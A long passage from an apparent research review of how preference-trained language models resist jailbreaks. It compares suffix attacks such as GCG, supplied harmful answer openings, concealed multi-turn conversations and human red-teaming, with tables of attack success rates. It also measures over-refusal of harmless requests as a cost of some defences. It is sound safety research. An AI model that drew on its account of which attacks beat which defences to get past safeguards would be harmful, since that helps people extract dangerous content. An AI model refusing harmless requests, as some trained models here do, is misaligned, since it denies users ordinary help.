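The difference between preference-trained models and the rest is less clear across the wider set of models. The table omits MPT-7B-Chat because Meade and colleagues didn't optimise suffixes on it.

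| Model | Preference training for safety | Harmful answers on static benchmarks, average | Average rise in ASR, suffix optimised on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Yes | 0.00% | 4.0 points |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Yes | 0.00% | 29.3 |
| Starling-7B-β | Yes | 1.02% | 32.0 |
| Starling-7B-α | Yes | 2.89% | 40.0 |
| Koala-7B | No | 20.41% | 40.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | No | 2.80% | 41.3 |
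| Gemma-7B-Chat | Yes | 0.20% | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2B-Chat | Yes | 1.60% | 50.7 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | No | 2.16% | 53.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | No | 12.07% | 54.7 |
| Guanaco-13B | No | 7.99% | 60.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | No | 12.02% | 65.3 |

The average rise was 33.3 points for the six preference-trained models and 52.4 for the six others. Much of that gap comes from Llama2. The Gemma and Starling models averaged 41.7 points, about the same as Vicuna-13B. Meade and colleagues describe the preference-trained models as "extremely hard to jailbreak" even with direct optimisation, but this fits only Llama2-13B-Chat. A suffix that makes Gemma-2B answer half of the harmful requests is a successful attack by most standards.

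For Llama2-13B-Chat, the 4.0 points amount to three harmful answers out of 75. All three came from one suffix, which worked on 12% of the requests. The other two suffixes had no effect, so an attacker would use only the one that worked.

Searching on both Llama2 models at once produced a stronger attack, though two of the three suffixes again failed completely. The averages were 12.0 points on the 13B model and 18.7 on the 7B model, so the successful suffix must have worked on 36% and 56% of the requests. Averages over several searches measure how reliable an attack method is, which was the researchers' purpose, but they understate what an attacker can do with the best suffix.

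Successful suffixes also worked on new requests. On 25 AdvBench requests not used in the search, the average rise was 26.7 points for Llama2-7B-Chat, close to the original 29.3, and 80.0 points for Vicuna-7B, up from 65.3. Meade and colleagues argue that their searches used more computing power than an average attacker has, which may be true, but the search for each suffix has to be run only once.

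The attack success rates include answers that were harmful in tone but had little or no practical value. In one published example, Gemma-7B gave shoplifting advice in the voice of Yoda. Such answers counted as successes because the researchers cut answers off at 64 tokens and didn't measure whether they were relevant or helpful.

### Transfer often fails, with or without safety training

Llama2 differed from the other models more clearly under transferred suffixes, which are optimised on other models, than under suffixes optimised on the target itself. Meade and colleagues tried 45 transferred suffixes from 15 other models and groups of models on each Llama2 model. None produced a harmful answer in 1,125 attempts per model, even though the sources included the other Llama2 model. Koala and Saferpaca, by contrast, were often vulnerable to transferred suffixes.

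The researchers reproduced some of the earlier transfer results when they followed the procedure of Zou and colleagues, who judged responses with a keyword rule and reported the best of three suffixes. The researchers attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing more models. Suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4. Results on closed products are hard to interpret either way, because their developers may have added filters or patched a known attack.

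A suffix's failure to transfer between models is weak evidence of good safety training, because suffixes can also fail to transfer for unrelated reasons. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a suffix optimised to make Gemma-2-2B answer in German. It worked on 90% of the training prompts on that model, 65% on an older Gemma model of similar size, and only 5% on the larger Gemma-2-9B, although developers don't train models to resist answering in German. The failure of suffixes to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2 could therefore reflect ordinary differences between the two models.

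Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, treat it as well established that suffixes transfer between models and ask when they do. They studied the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing. The best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushed that activity away from refusal. For some models, how strongly the request activated refusal on its own also mattered. They used these findings to design stronger attacks. Their account is compatible with Meade and colleagues' results, since a suffix could push hard enough for one model and not for another, but it means that the failure of 45 suffixes doesn't rule out a better one.

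Starling-α is an exception to the rule that preference-trained models resist transfer. Its developers made it by adding preference training to OpenChat-3.5, so the two are close to a before-and-after pair. Suffixes optimised on OpenChat raised OpenChat's own ASR by 53.3 points and Starling-α's by 54.7, so the added training gave no protection against them. Suffixes optimised directly on Starling-α raised its ASR by less, 40.0 points, but with three suffixes per model that difference could easily be due to chance. OpenChat's suffixes had no effect on Starling-β, a later version, possibly because of better preference training or other changes.

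### What else differed between the models

Meta trained its chat models on far more safety data than the 2,000 examples in Saferpaca, and gave them supervised safety training before RLHF. Meade and colleagues note that several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive human red-teaming. A comparison between Llama2-7B-Chat and Saferpaca therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences, not just preference training.

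The models also had different system messages, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, because the researchers ran each model with its usual one. The messages for the Llama2 and Starling models contained long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while those for Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala were mainly instructions to give helpful and polite answers. Some of the resistance in the table could therefore come from the system messages. They can't explain the contrast with Saferpaca or DistilLlama2, which used Llama2's message, and the Gemma models had no system message.

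None of the six preference-trained models was trained with a limit on the average harmfulness score of its responses, which is Safe RLHF's central idea. Meta came closest by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but it didn't set such a limit. The results are therefore evidence about preference training for safety in a broad sense, but little evidence about whether an explicit constraint would add anything.

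### How the journal version narrowed the claim

The first preprint, from April 2024, had no experiment that separated preference training from these other factors. It concluded that models trained only on supervised examples "lack the adversarial robustness" of preference-trained ones. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, August 2025), repeats that conclusion with an important exception.

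Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on the HH data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. On the static benchmarks, the DPO version gave 16 harmful answers out of 443, compared with 38 for the other version. Under attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose equally quickly and by a similar amount for both. The DPO version therefore roughly kept its initial advantage, but on AdvBench requests without a suffix, that advantage was only one request out of 25.

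Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. They may be right, since a 1.3-billion-parameter model is a poor substitute for Llama2-7B-Chat. But in the study's only comparison that keeps the model and data the same, DPO improved the static score without making the model harder to attack. They therefore limit their claim to the weakness of supervised fine-tuning, and allow that data and scale may matter as well as the training method. This fits the evidence better than their abstract, which still presents the difference as one between two kinds of training.

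The claim about transfer also became more modest. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* originally offered its results as evidence against "reliable universal transfer". The journal version drops "universal" from the title and argues only that suffixes don't transfer consistently. Both versions say that suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models may still exist.

The journal version adds two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, to show that the problem wasn't peculiar to GCG. Their suffixes also transferred poorly, especially to preference-trained models. However, the researchers' versions of these attacks were often much weaker than the originals, even on the models used for the search. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST reached an ASR of 33.3%, compared with a reported 95.0%, and AutoDAN reached 46.67%, compared with a reported 97.69%. AutoDAN did better than reported when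 transferred to Guanaco-7B. An attack that performs poorly on the model used for the search is unlikely to do well on others, so these additions strengthen the case only slightly.

### Resistance to one attack as a lower limit on risk

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported near-total success on several of the same models, including both Llama2 models, in the same month as the first preprint. It used attacks adjusted to each target, unlike Meade and colleagues' standard GCG procedure.

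Llama2-13B-Chat's measured ASR varied widely with the attack. It was 0% on plain requests, 4% on average with suffixes optimised on the model, 12% with the best of those and 36% with the best suffix from the joint search. Under adaptive attack it approached 100%. The tests used different requests and judges, so the last figure isn't exactly comparable with the others, but those differences couldn't make a robust model fail almost every time.

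A measured ASR is a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. If one suffix works on 36% of requests, a better attack may work on more, and a successful suffix may exist even when a particular search fails to find one. Llama2-7B-Chat's advantage over Saferpaca could therefore be large against GCG but almost nothing against an adaptive attacker.

The advantage is still worth having because many would-be attackers can only copy published suffixes. These results suggest that such attackers would often succeed against Saferpaca but fail against Llama2-7B-Chat. A developer comparing the two models' static scores would have seen almost none of this difference.

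## DPO-trained models under several kinds of jailbreak

The results for Llama2-13B-Chat, which range from 4% to nearly 100%, came from different research groups using different requests and judges. A few studies instead each test a single DPO-trained model against several attacks under the same conditions, and their findings differ widely. In one, DPO helped more under attack than on plain requests. In another, it barely changed the score on plain requests, but one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 80%.

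### Ten attacks on one model in 2024

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) took a public model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO on a public preference dataset. They tested the model before and after DPO on the first 100 AdvBench requests, without an attack and then with ten attacks. They also tested E-DPO, their modified version of DPO. The table shows the share of harmful answers for some of the attacks.

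| Attack | What the attacker varies | Before DPO | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | A computed suffix | 80% | 47% | 38% |
| AutoPrompt | A computed suffix | 37% | 39% | 15% |
| AutoDAN | A readable prompt, improved by genetic search | 91% | 44% | 31% |
| PAIR | The wording, using an attacker model | 65% | 50% | 41% |
| TAP | The wording, using an attacker model that explores several branches | 78% | 61% | 53% |
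| Human-written jailbreaks | A choice from existing prompts | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| Mean of all ten attacks | | 43.5% | 31.2% | 23.0% |

After DPO, the model refused every plain request but gave harmful answers to 61% of them under TAP, so the static score was a very poor guide to its behaviour under attack. DPO still lowered the mean ASR under attack by about 12 points, compared with 6 points on the plain requests. The share of the gain that remained under attack was therefore about 200%. It exceeds 100% because the earlier model already refused 94 of the 100 plain requests, which left little room for improvement.

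Results were less favourable on HarmBench, another public benchmark of harmful requests. DPO lowered plain ASR from 32.25% to 27.50%, but mean ASR under attack fell only from 45.7% to 43.5%, so about half of the small gain remained. Five of the ten attacks, including AutoPrompt and the human-written jailbreaks, succeeded slightly more often after DPO than before.

### A reference model that sees a safer prompt

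Su and colleagues designed E-DPO after a theoretical analysis of why jailbreaks persist. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. A jailbreak changes the query and keeps the concept. They assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that an attacker can shift the model's answer probabilities by some distance ε. An attacker can then find a jailbreak with probability at least

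$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\big)$$

where *n* is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a* grows with the share of those answers that are harmful, and γ_s measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the safe region. If γ_s is large enough, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore supports the title only for models whose training has not made them extremely safe.

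The practical proposal concerns the reference model. Ordinary preference training starts from the reference model's probability for each answer and adjusts it by the reward. If the reference model readily answers harmful requests, some of that tendency carries over. E-DPO gives the reference model a different prompt, *x_s*, which is the harmful request with an added instruction to follow ethical standards. The best solution becomes

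$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model answers a request harmfully 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time with the added instruction. If the reward multiplies the odds of a refusal by nine, ordinary training leaves a 10% chance of a harmful answer and E-DPO leaves about 1.2%. Only the reference model receives the instruction, and the change requires no extra training compute.

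The benefit was smaller in the experiment. Mean ASR under attack fell from 31.2% with DPO to 23.0% with E-DPO on AdvBench, and from 43.5% to 38.3% on HarmBench. Nearly a third of the AdvBench improvement came from the AutoPrompt attack alone. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, E-DPO scored 6.6 and DPO 6.8. Adding the instruction to harmless training prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method also needs a reliable way to identify harmful prompts, for which Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

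### Cleaner pairs in a deliberate order

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the training data and its order but not the DPO loss. They began with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer safe or unsafe. Even the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840.

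They then sorted these pairs from easy to hard for each model. The model first answers the prompt itself, and a small text encoder turns this answer, *ŷ*, and the two stored answers into vectors, written *e*. The ease of a pair is

$$m = \cos\big(e_{\hat{y}},\, e_{y_w}\big) - \cos\big(e_{\hat{y}},\, e_{y_l}\big)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, *m* is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are the other way round, *m* is −0.5 and the pair is hard.

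Their method, Staged-Competence, trains on the easiest third of the pairs, then the middle third, then the hardest. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. Each stage also starts with its easier pairs and adds harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly, so about half of the stage's pairs are available a quarter of the way through. Because easy pairs are available for longer, the model trains on them more often, so the method changes how much weight each pair gets as well as the order.

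The starting models were "abliterated" versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, meaning that other developers had removed their built-in refusals. This gives the comparison a clear baseline. The table averages harmful answers over the three models. The plain requests come from three benchmarks, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI.

| Training | Plain requests | Supplied harmful opening | Transferred GCG suffix |
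|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Standard DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

When an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, standard DPO retained about two-thirds of its harmlessness gain and Staged-Competence retained about 85%. These shares are approximate because the tests with and without the attack used different requests.

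Replacing the reference model between stages lets the final model drift further from where it began, since each stage penalises only drift since the last replacement. That could strengthen training regardless of the order of the pairs. But the three-stage version with randomly ordered pairs used the same replacements and did much worse, so drift alone can't explain the improvement.

All these percentages depend on GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers it had rated safe and found 13 harmful. The lowest rates in the table therefore probably understate the harm, although the sample also included answers from untrained models.

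### Which attacks responded to the new training

In the main result, the mean attack success rate across five attacks fell from 33.6% with standard DPO to 22.7% with Staged-Competence on LLaMA-3-8B, from 48.0% to 31.2% on Qwen3-8B, and from 30.8% to 8.8% on Yi-1.5-9B.

Only three of the five attacks adapted to the trained model. BEAST builds a suffix from the target's own next-token probabilities. PAIR uses another language model to reword the request after each refusal. The adaptive attack changes a suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree. The supplied-opening attack gave every model the same openings. For GCG, Kumar and colleagues computed suffixes on the original models, with their refusals intact, and applied them unchanged to the trained models.

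| ASR, standard DPO → Staged-Competence | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 41.6% → 29.1% | 60.0% → 23.5% | 34.2% → 15.3% |
| Transferred GCG suffix | 23.6% → 10.4% | 31.6% → 13.4% | 16.4% → 2.7% |
| Mean of the three fitted attacks | 34.3% → 24.7% | 49.5% → 39.7% | 34.5% → 8.7% |

Much of Qwen3-8B's improvement was against the two attacks that did not adapt, and fitted attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time. Yi-1.5-9B improved against both kinds. Each fitted attack was tested on only 40 requests, so one request changes a run's result by 2.5 points. The adaptive search ran once per request without restarts, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

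The GCG result is weak evidence of robustness because there is no sign that the suffixes helped the attacker. Standard DPO models gave harmful answers about as often to requests with a suffix as to plain requests, and untrained models gave them less often when there was a suffix, though the two sets of requests differed. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes often fail on models other than the one used to compute them.

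Kumar and colleagues also applied their method to the original models, which a developer would be more likely to start from. These models already refused nearly all harmful requests, and the largest improvement was on SORRY-Bench, where LLaMA-3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. They report results only for plain requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new order helps a safety-trained model resist attacks.

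### What the choice of data contributes

Every method in the main comparison used the cleaned pairs, so the comparison can't show what the cleaning contributed. A supplementary experiment gives some indication. Kumar and colleagues built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in the cleaned set, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. After standard DPO on these pairs, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful answers to 72.2% of plain requests, compared with 23.6% in a similar single run on the cleaned set. Ordering the BeaverTails pairs lowered the rate only to 65.6%.

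For this model, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the order of the pairs. On Qwen3-8B, order mattered more. Ordering the BeaverTails pairs lowered the rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, while standard DPO on the cleaned set gave 32.9%. The two datasets differ in more than label quality. For example, the BeaverTails pairs covered only 4,617 prompts, so many pairs repeated the same request.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, tested a data selection method under attack. They wanted to train on 30,000 of 259,000 preference pairs from five datasets. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, which gave a vector in the direction that training should move the model. They used a measure similar to volume to select pairs whose vectors are long and point in different directions. Two vectors of length 1 at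 a right angle span an area of 1, but if they are only 10 degrees apart, the area is 0.17, so a pair that nearly duplicates another adds little.

| Pairs used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain HarmBench requests | AutoDAN | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 81.7% | 51.0% |
| 30,000 at random | 0.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 30,000 chosen with a language model's scores | 4.0% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
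| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.5% |

Training on randomly chosen pairs achieved most of the improvement. AutoDAN's success rate fell by 75 points with random pairs and by 81 with the pairs DOG-DPO selected. Selection mattered more for the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, where the average attack success rate over four tests was 25.4% before training, 18.9% with random pairs, 3.4% with selected pairs and 2.3% with all 259,000 pairs.

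The pool also included 6,410 pairs made to defend against jailbreaks. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would contain about 740 of them, so part of the resistance may come from training on similar attacks.

Choosing preference pairs only by how strongly their answers differed raised AutoDAN's success rate from 2.9% to 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the rule picks similar, easy pairs. Wang and colleagues had also found the highest attack success rates when preferred and rejected answers were easiest to tell apart.

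### When the answer has already begun

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow alignment. Because each token depends on those before it, a model that starts with "I cannot" goes on to refuse, but one that starts by agreeing continues much as it would have without the training.

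If this is right, an attacker who can write the beginning of the answer, as anyone running an open-weight model can, should recover most of the harmful behaviour. The trained model's probabilities should also be close to the untrained model's further into a harmful answer.

Some models fit the prediction well. In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AdvBench and got harmful answers to 0.8% of plain requests and 61.9% of requests with a harmful opening supplied. The rates were 6.5% and 90.8% for the base version of the model after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

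Kumar and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that safety training changes only the first few tokens of an answer. They started the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful one, which should be enough to get past a few tokens of refusal. With these openings, models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers 45.3% of the time, up from 23.5% on plain requests. But untrained models gave harmful answers 86.3% of the time with the same openings. DPO therefore still lowered the rate by 41 points, which it could not have done by changing only the first few tokens. The judge also evaluated the supplied opening along with the rest of the answer, so it may have counted some late refusals as harmful.

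Across 200 unsafe answers, the average log-probability of tokens between positions 20 and 100 fell by 3.3 after standard DPO and by 9.0 after Staged-Competence. A fall of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even standard DPO had a considerable effect well beyond the opening of an answer.

Part of that fall could be general drift, because DPO can make good answers less likely too. In *Suan*, the likelihood of the preferred answers dropped sharply during DPO training of Gemma-2. A similar measurement on safe answers would help show how much of the fall is drift. The supplied-opening test is better evidence that deeper changes matter, because it is based on what the model writes after the opening.

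### Adding reasoning before the answer

Feng and colleagues tried to make a model assess each request before answering it. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4o taught the model to produce short passages of reasoning that applied written safety rules. DPO then taught it to prefer correct assessments to ones that started with a mistake and corrected it, and to prefer both to ones that stayed mistaken.

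The table shows ASR on AdvBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Backtrack is an earlier method that teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer it has begun and start again.

| Further training | No attack | Supplied opening | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 61.9% | 0% | 8% |
| DPO on ordinary data | 0.6% | 59.2% | 80% | 70% |
| Backtrack | 0.2% | 0.4% | 50% | 52% |
| Reasoning, supervised stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
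| Reasoning, then DPO (ERPO) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DPO on ordinary data slightly improved the model's score on plain requests but eliminated its resistance to AutoDAN and most of its resistance to GCG. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed this damage. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data did similar damage, with attack success rates of 90% and 72%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

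ERPO's success against supplied openings doesn't show that reasoning is needed, because its training included answers that had already begun harmfully. Backtrack was trained on similar examples and did almost as well on this test. But Backtrack still failed about half the time against AutoDAN and GCG, so training on harmful openings can't explain ERPO's results on those two attacks, which are most likely due to the added reasoning.

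Showing how robust the reasoning is would take a more specific attack. Searches such as GCG usually look for inputs that make a model open its answer with agreement, but an ERPO model opens with an assessment of the request. An attacker who knew this could search for inputs that make the model assess the request as "safe".

Most of the resistance was already there before ERPO's DPO stage. On HarmBench, that stage made little difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its ASR stayed at 7.5% on plain requests and fell from 8.75% to 7.5% when the start of the response was supplied. The base model improved more, from 11.25% to 0% on plain requests and from 18.75% to 3.75% with the start supplied.

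DPO also helped both models with scientific requests, where the danger may be hidden in the notation for a molecule or protein. On SciSafeEval, a benchmark of such requests, it lowered the instruct model's ASR from 72.4% to 54.2%, so the finished model still gave harmful answers to more than half of them, even without any attack. Reasoning about the rules helps little when the model doesn't recognise that a substance is hazardous.

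### Refused harmless requests

The table shows how often the models refused XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words. For ERPO, it instead shows the share of replies that Feng and colleagues did not count as appropriate.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO to Staged-Competence | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Yi-1.5-9B | 1.6% | 1.1% |
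| No further training to DPO on pairs chosen by DOG-DPO | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| No further training to ERPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.5% | 3.0% |

The measured loss in performance is small, and ERPO even improved on the original model, though its reasoning makes every answer slower. Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than standard DPO on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

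*Suan* reports a much higher cost for DPO. Across eight base models, DPO and a variant called SafeDPO gave some of the lowest rates of harmful answers on plain requests but refused far more harmless ones. The Suan method changes the objective to prevent this. Because standard DPO can make both answers less likely, Suan adds a separate penalty when either answer's probability moves away from the reference model's:

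$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

The constant τ reduces the weight that training gives to pairs the model already ranks correctly. Suan was nearly as safe as DPO on plain requests and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Its developers leave jailbreaks to future work, so it is unclear whether DPO's extra refusals gave any protection against attack that Suan lacks.

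*DOG-DPO* reports that SDPO, another way of selecting training pairs, brought Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 0% on HarmBench, AutoDAN and WildJailbreak. But the same model also refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, some of which imitate the form of a jailbreak, so it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack. The low XSTest refusal rates for Staged-Competence and ERPO don't rule out the same behavior, because XSTest's short, direct questions could easily miss it.

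## Multi-turn conversations against models that resist single prompts

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections use a single message, but a conversation gives an attacker more opportunities. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) reports results for two defended models on which six automated attacks had a combined success rate of 10% or less. When experienced people talked to the models, one gave harmful answers to 52% of the same requests and the other to 75%. The study is by Scale AI, which does red-teaming commercially.

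### Four defences and the people who attacked them

All four defences in the study start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR (representation rerouting) and CYGNET, a closed product from the same developers, alter the model's internal activity to make harmful content less likely. LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs that activity during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

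As Li, Han and colleagues describe them, none of the four defences is a form of preference training. Meta had already used preference data to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study reports no human attacks on that model without a defence in place, so it can't show how much any of the defences helped.

The attackers worked on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Most of the attackers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They used a chat interface with three temperature settings, and couldn't see the model's internals, edit its replies or write the start of an answer. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker got only a partial answer, a second started afresh without seeing the first attempt.

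A reviewer then checked every attempt that an attacker had rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected the attempt, a third attacker tried, and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o made the final check and could only remove successes. It accepted 88% to 94% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved, depending on the defence, so the reported rates are lower than those based on human review alone.

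For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks: AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR, Zero-Shot, AutoPrompt and GCG. The last two use the model's weights, which gives them more access than the human attackers had. In the combined rate, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| ASR on HarmBench | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% in its developers' own tests |
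| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | Not run |
| Human conversations | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Gap between people and the combined attacks | 43.4 points | 65.4 points | 19.6 points | Not comparable |

The gap of roughly 19 to 65 percentage points covers only the three open defences. CYGNET's 0% comes from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. The gap is smallest for DERTA because the automated attacks had already broken it on most requests.

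Automated results also poorly predicted how the defences would rank against human attackers. RR and LAT performed almost equally well against the six automated attacks, but people succeeded far more often against LAT. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but was more vulnerable to people.

### Skill, time and extra turns

Li, Han and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated success rates. The human attackers had several turns and could vary the temperature, while the automated attacks had one turn, a fixed computing budget and, in two cases, access to the weights. Human red-teaming also costs far more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. The group of human attackers varied between defences, though each defence faced at least six people.

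The study also did not test how the same people would do with only one message. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but some of these might have worked in one turn if the attackers had been limited to that. The gap therefore reflects human skill and persistence as well as the conversation itself. It is good evidence that the defences were weaker than their automated scores suggested, but it is much less informative about how much the extra turns contributed.

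The team released the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 user prompts, or about five per conversation. The dataset omits the models' replies and many conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Other researchers now replay MHJ's user turns to new models. This evaluation is static even though it has multiple turns, because the later turns were written in reply to a different model in 2024.

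### The same request with and without a conversation

Two later experiments isolate the effect of the conversation better. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, wrote 1,500 five-turn conversations and sent the final request of each to seven models twice, once after the first four turns and once alone. A language model judged the answers and agreed with people 98% of the time.

| Harmful answers to the final request | Illegal activities: alone → after the conversation | Offensive content: alone → after the conversation |
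|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% → 33.5% | 88.0% → 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% → 59.4% | 73.8% → 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% → 43.9% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% → 1.7% | 0.6% → 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

GPT-4o Mini almost never failed when asked about illegal activities in a single request, but adding earlier turns raised its failure rate almost fiftyfold. GPT-4o, however, produced offensive content less often with the earlier turns than without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only two harmful answers in 1,500 conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave about 22. The scripts were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to these two models' replies might have done better. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025.

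Kumarappan and Mujoo propose having a safety system judge the last request again without the rest of the conversation. For requests about illegal activities, this might bring GPT-4o Mini back to about 0.7%, but GPT-5 only to about 29%. The method would fail altogether when the last request looks harmless by itself.

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested the number of turns separately from the concealment of the user's purpose, and found that concealment had the larger effect. Adding turns around an openly harmful request barely changed GPT-4o's ASR, which went from 0.6% to 0.9%. Concealing the purpose in a single prompt raised it to 64.7%, and doing so over three turns raised it to 87.6%. Across ten models, spreading the concealed request over three turns increased ASR for seven and reduced it for three. Llama3-8B's ASR fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, perhaps because small models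 lose track of a complicated scenario.

### Why training on single exchanges may not carry over

The usual explanation has two parts. An attacker can spread a harmful aim over several turns, so that each message looks acceptable by itself. The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it continues from, so a slightly too helpful reply makes the next one easier to obtain. Single-turn data such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF don't train a model to handle either.

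Li, Han and colleagues suggest that refusal training on short, single exchanges may explain their results, and cite PKU-SafeRLHF as an example of such training. They didn't test this explanation by retraining a defence on conversations. Measurements do show that earlier turns can change the answer to an identical request, and that the opening turns of an attack often reveal little about its intent. In one 2026 test, a model trained to look for manipulation answered normally on 97% of first turns in attack conversations and refused on 76% of seventh turns.

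A mathematical version of the argument comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*. They prove that, without further assumptions, a low training loss on single exchanges puts no useful limit on the risk in a conversation. Two models can have the same loss and behave completely differently in conversations that the training data don't cover. Small risks also add up. If a model that has been safe so far has at least a chance *p* of failing at each turn, the chance of at least one failure in *T* turns is at least

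$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

With *p* at 5%, that is 40% over ten turns.

Safety training can still carry over under certain conditions. Let *B* be the risk that the original model would carry if it were placed in the conversations that attackers have with the trained one. The expected number of unsafe replies from the trained model is then at most

$$\big[\,1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\,\big]\,B + L$$

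Here ρ is the share of *B* that arises at points where the training data has an example with the same harmful aim. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harm in those examples, ε measures how much the conversation differs from them, and *L* is any risk that training added elsewhere.

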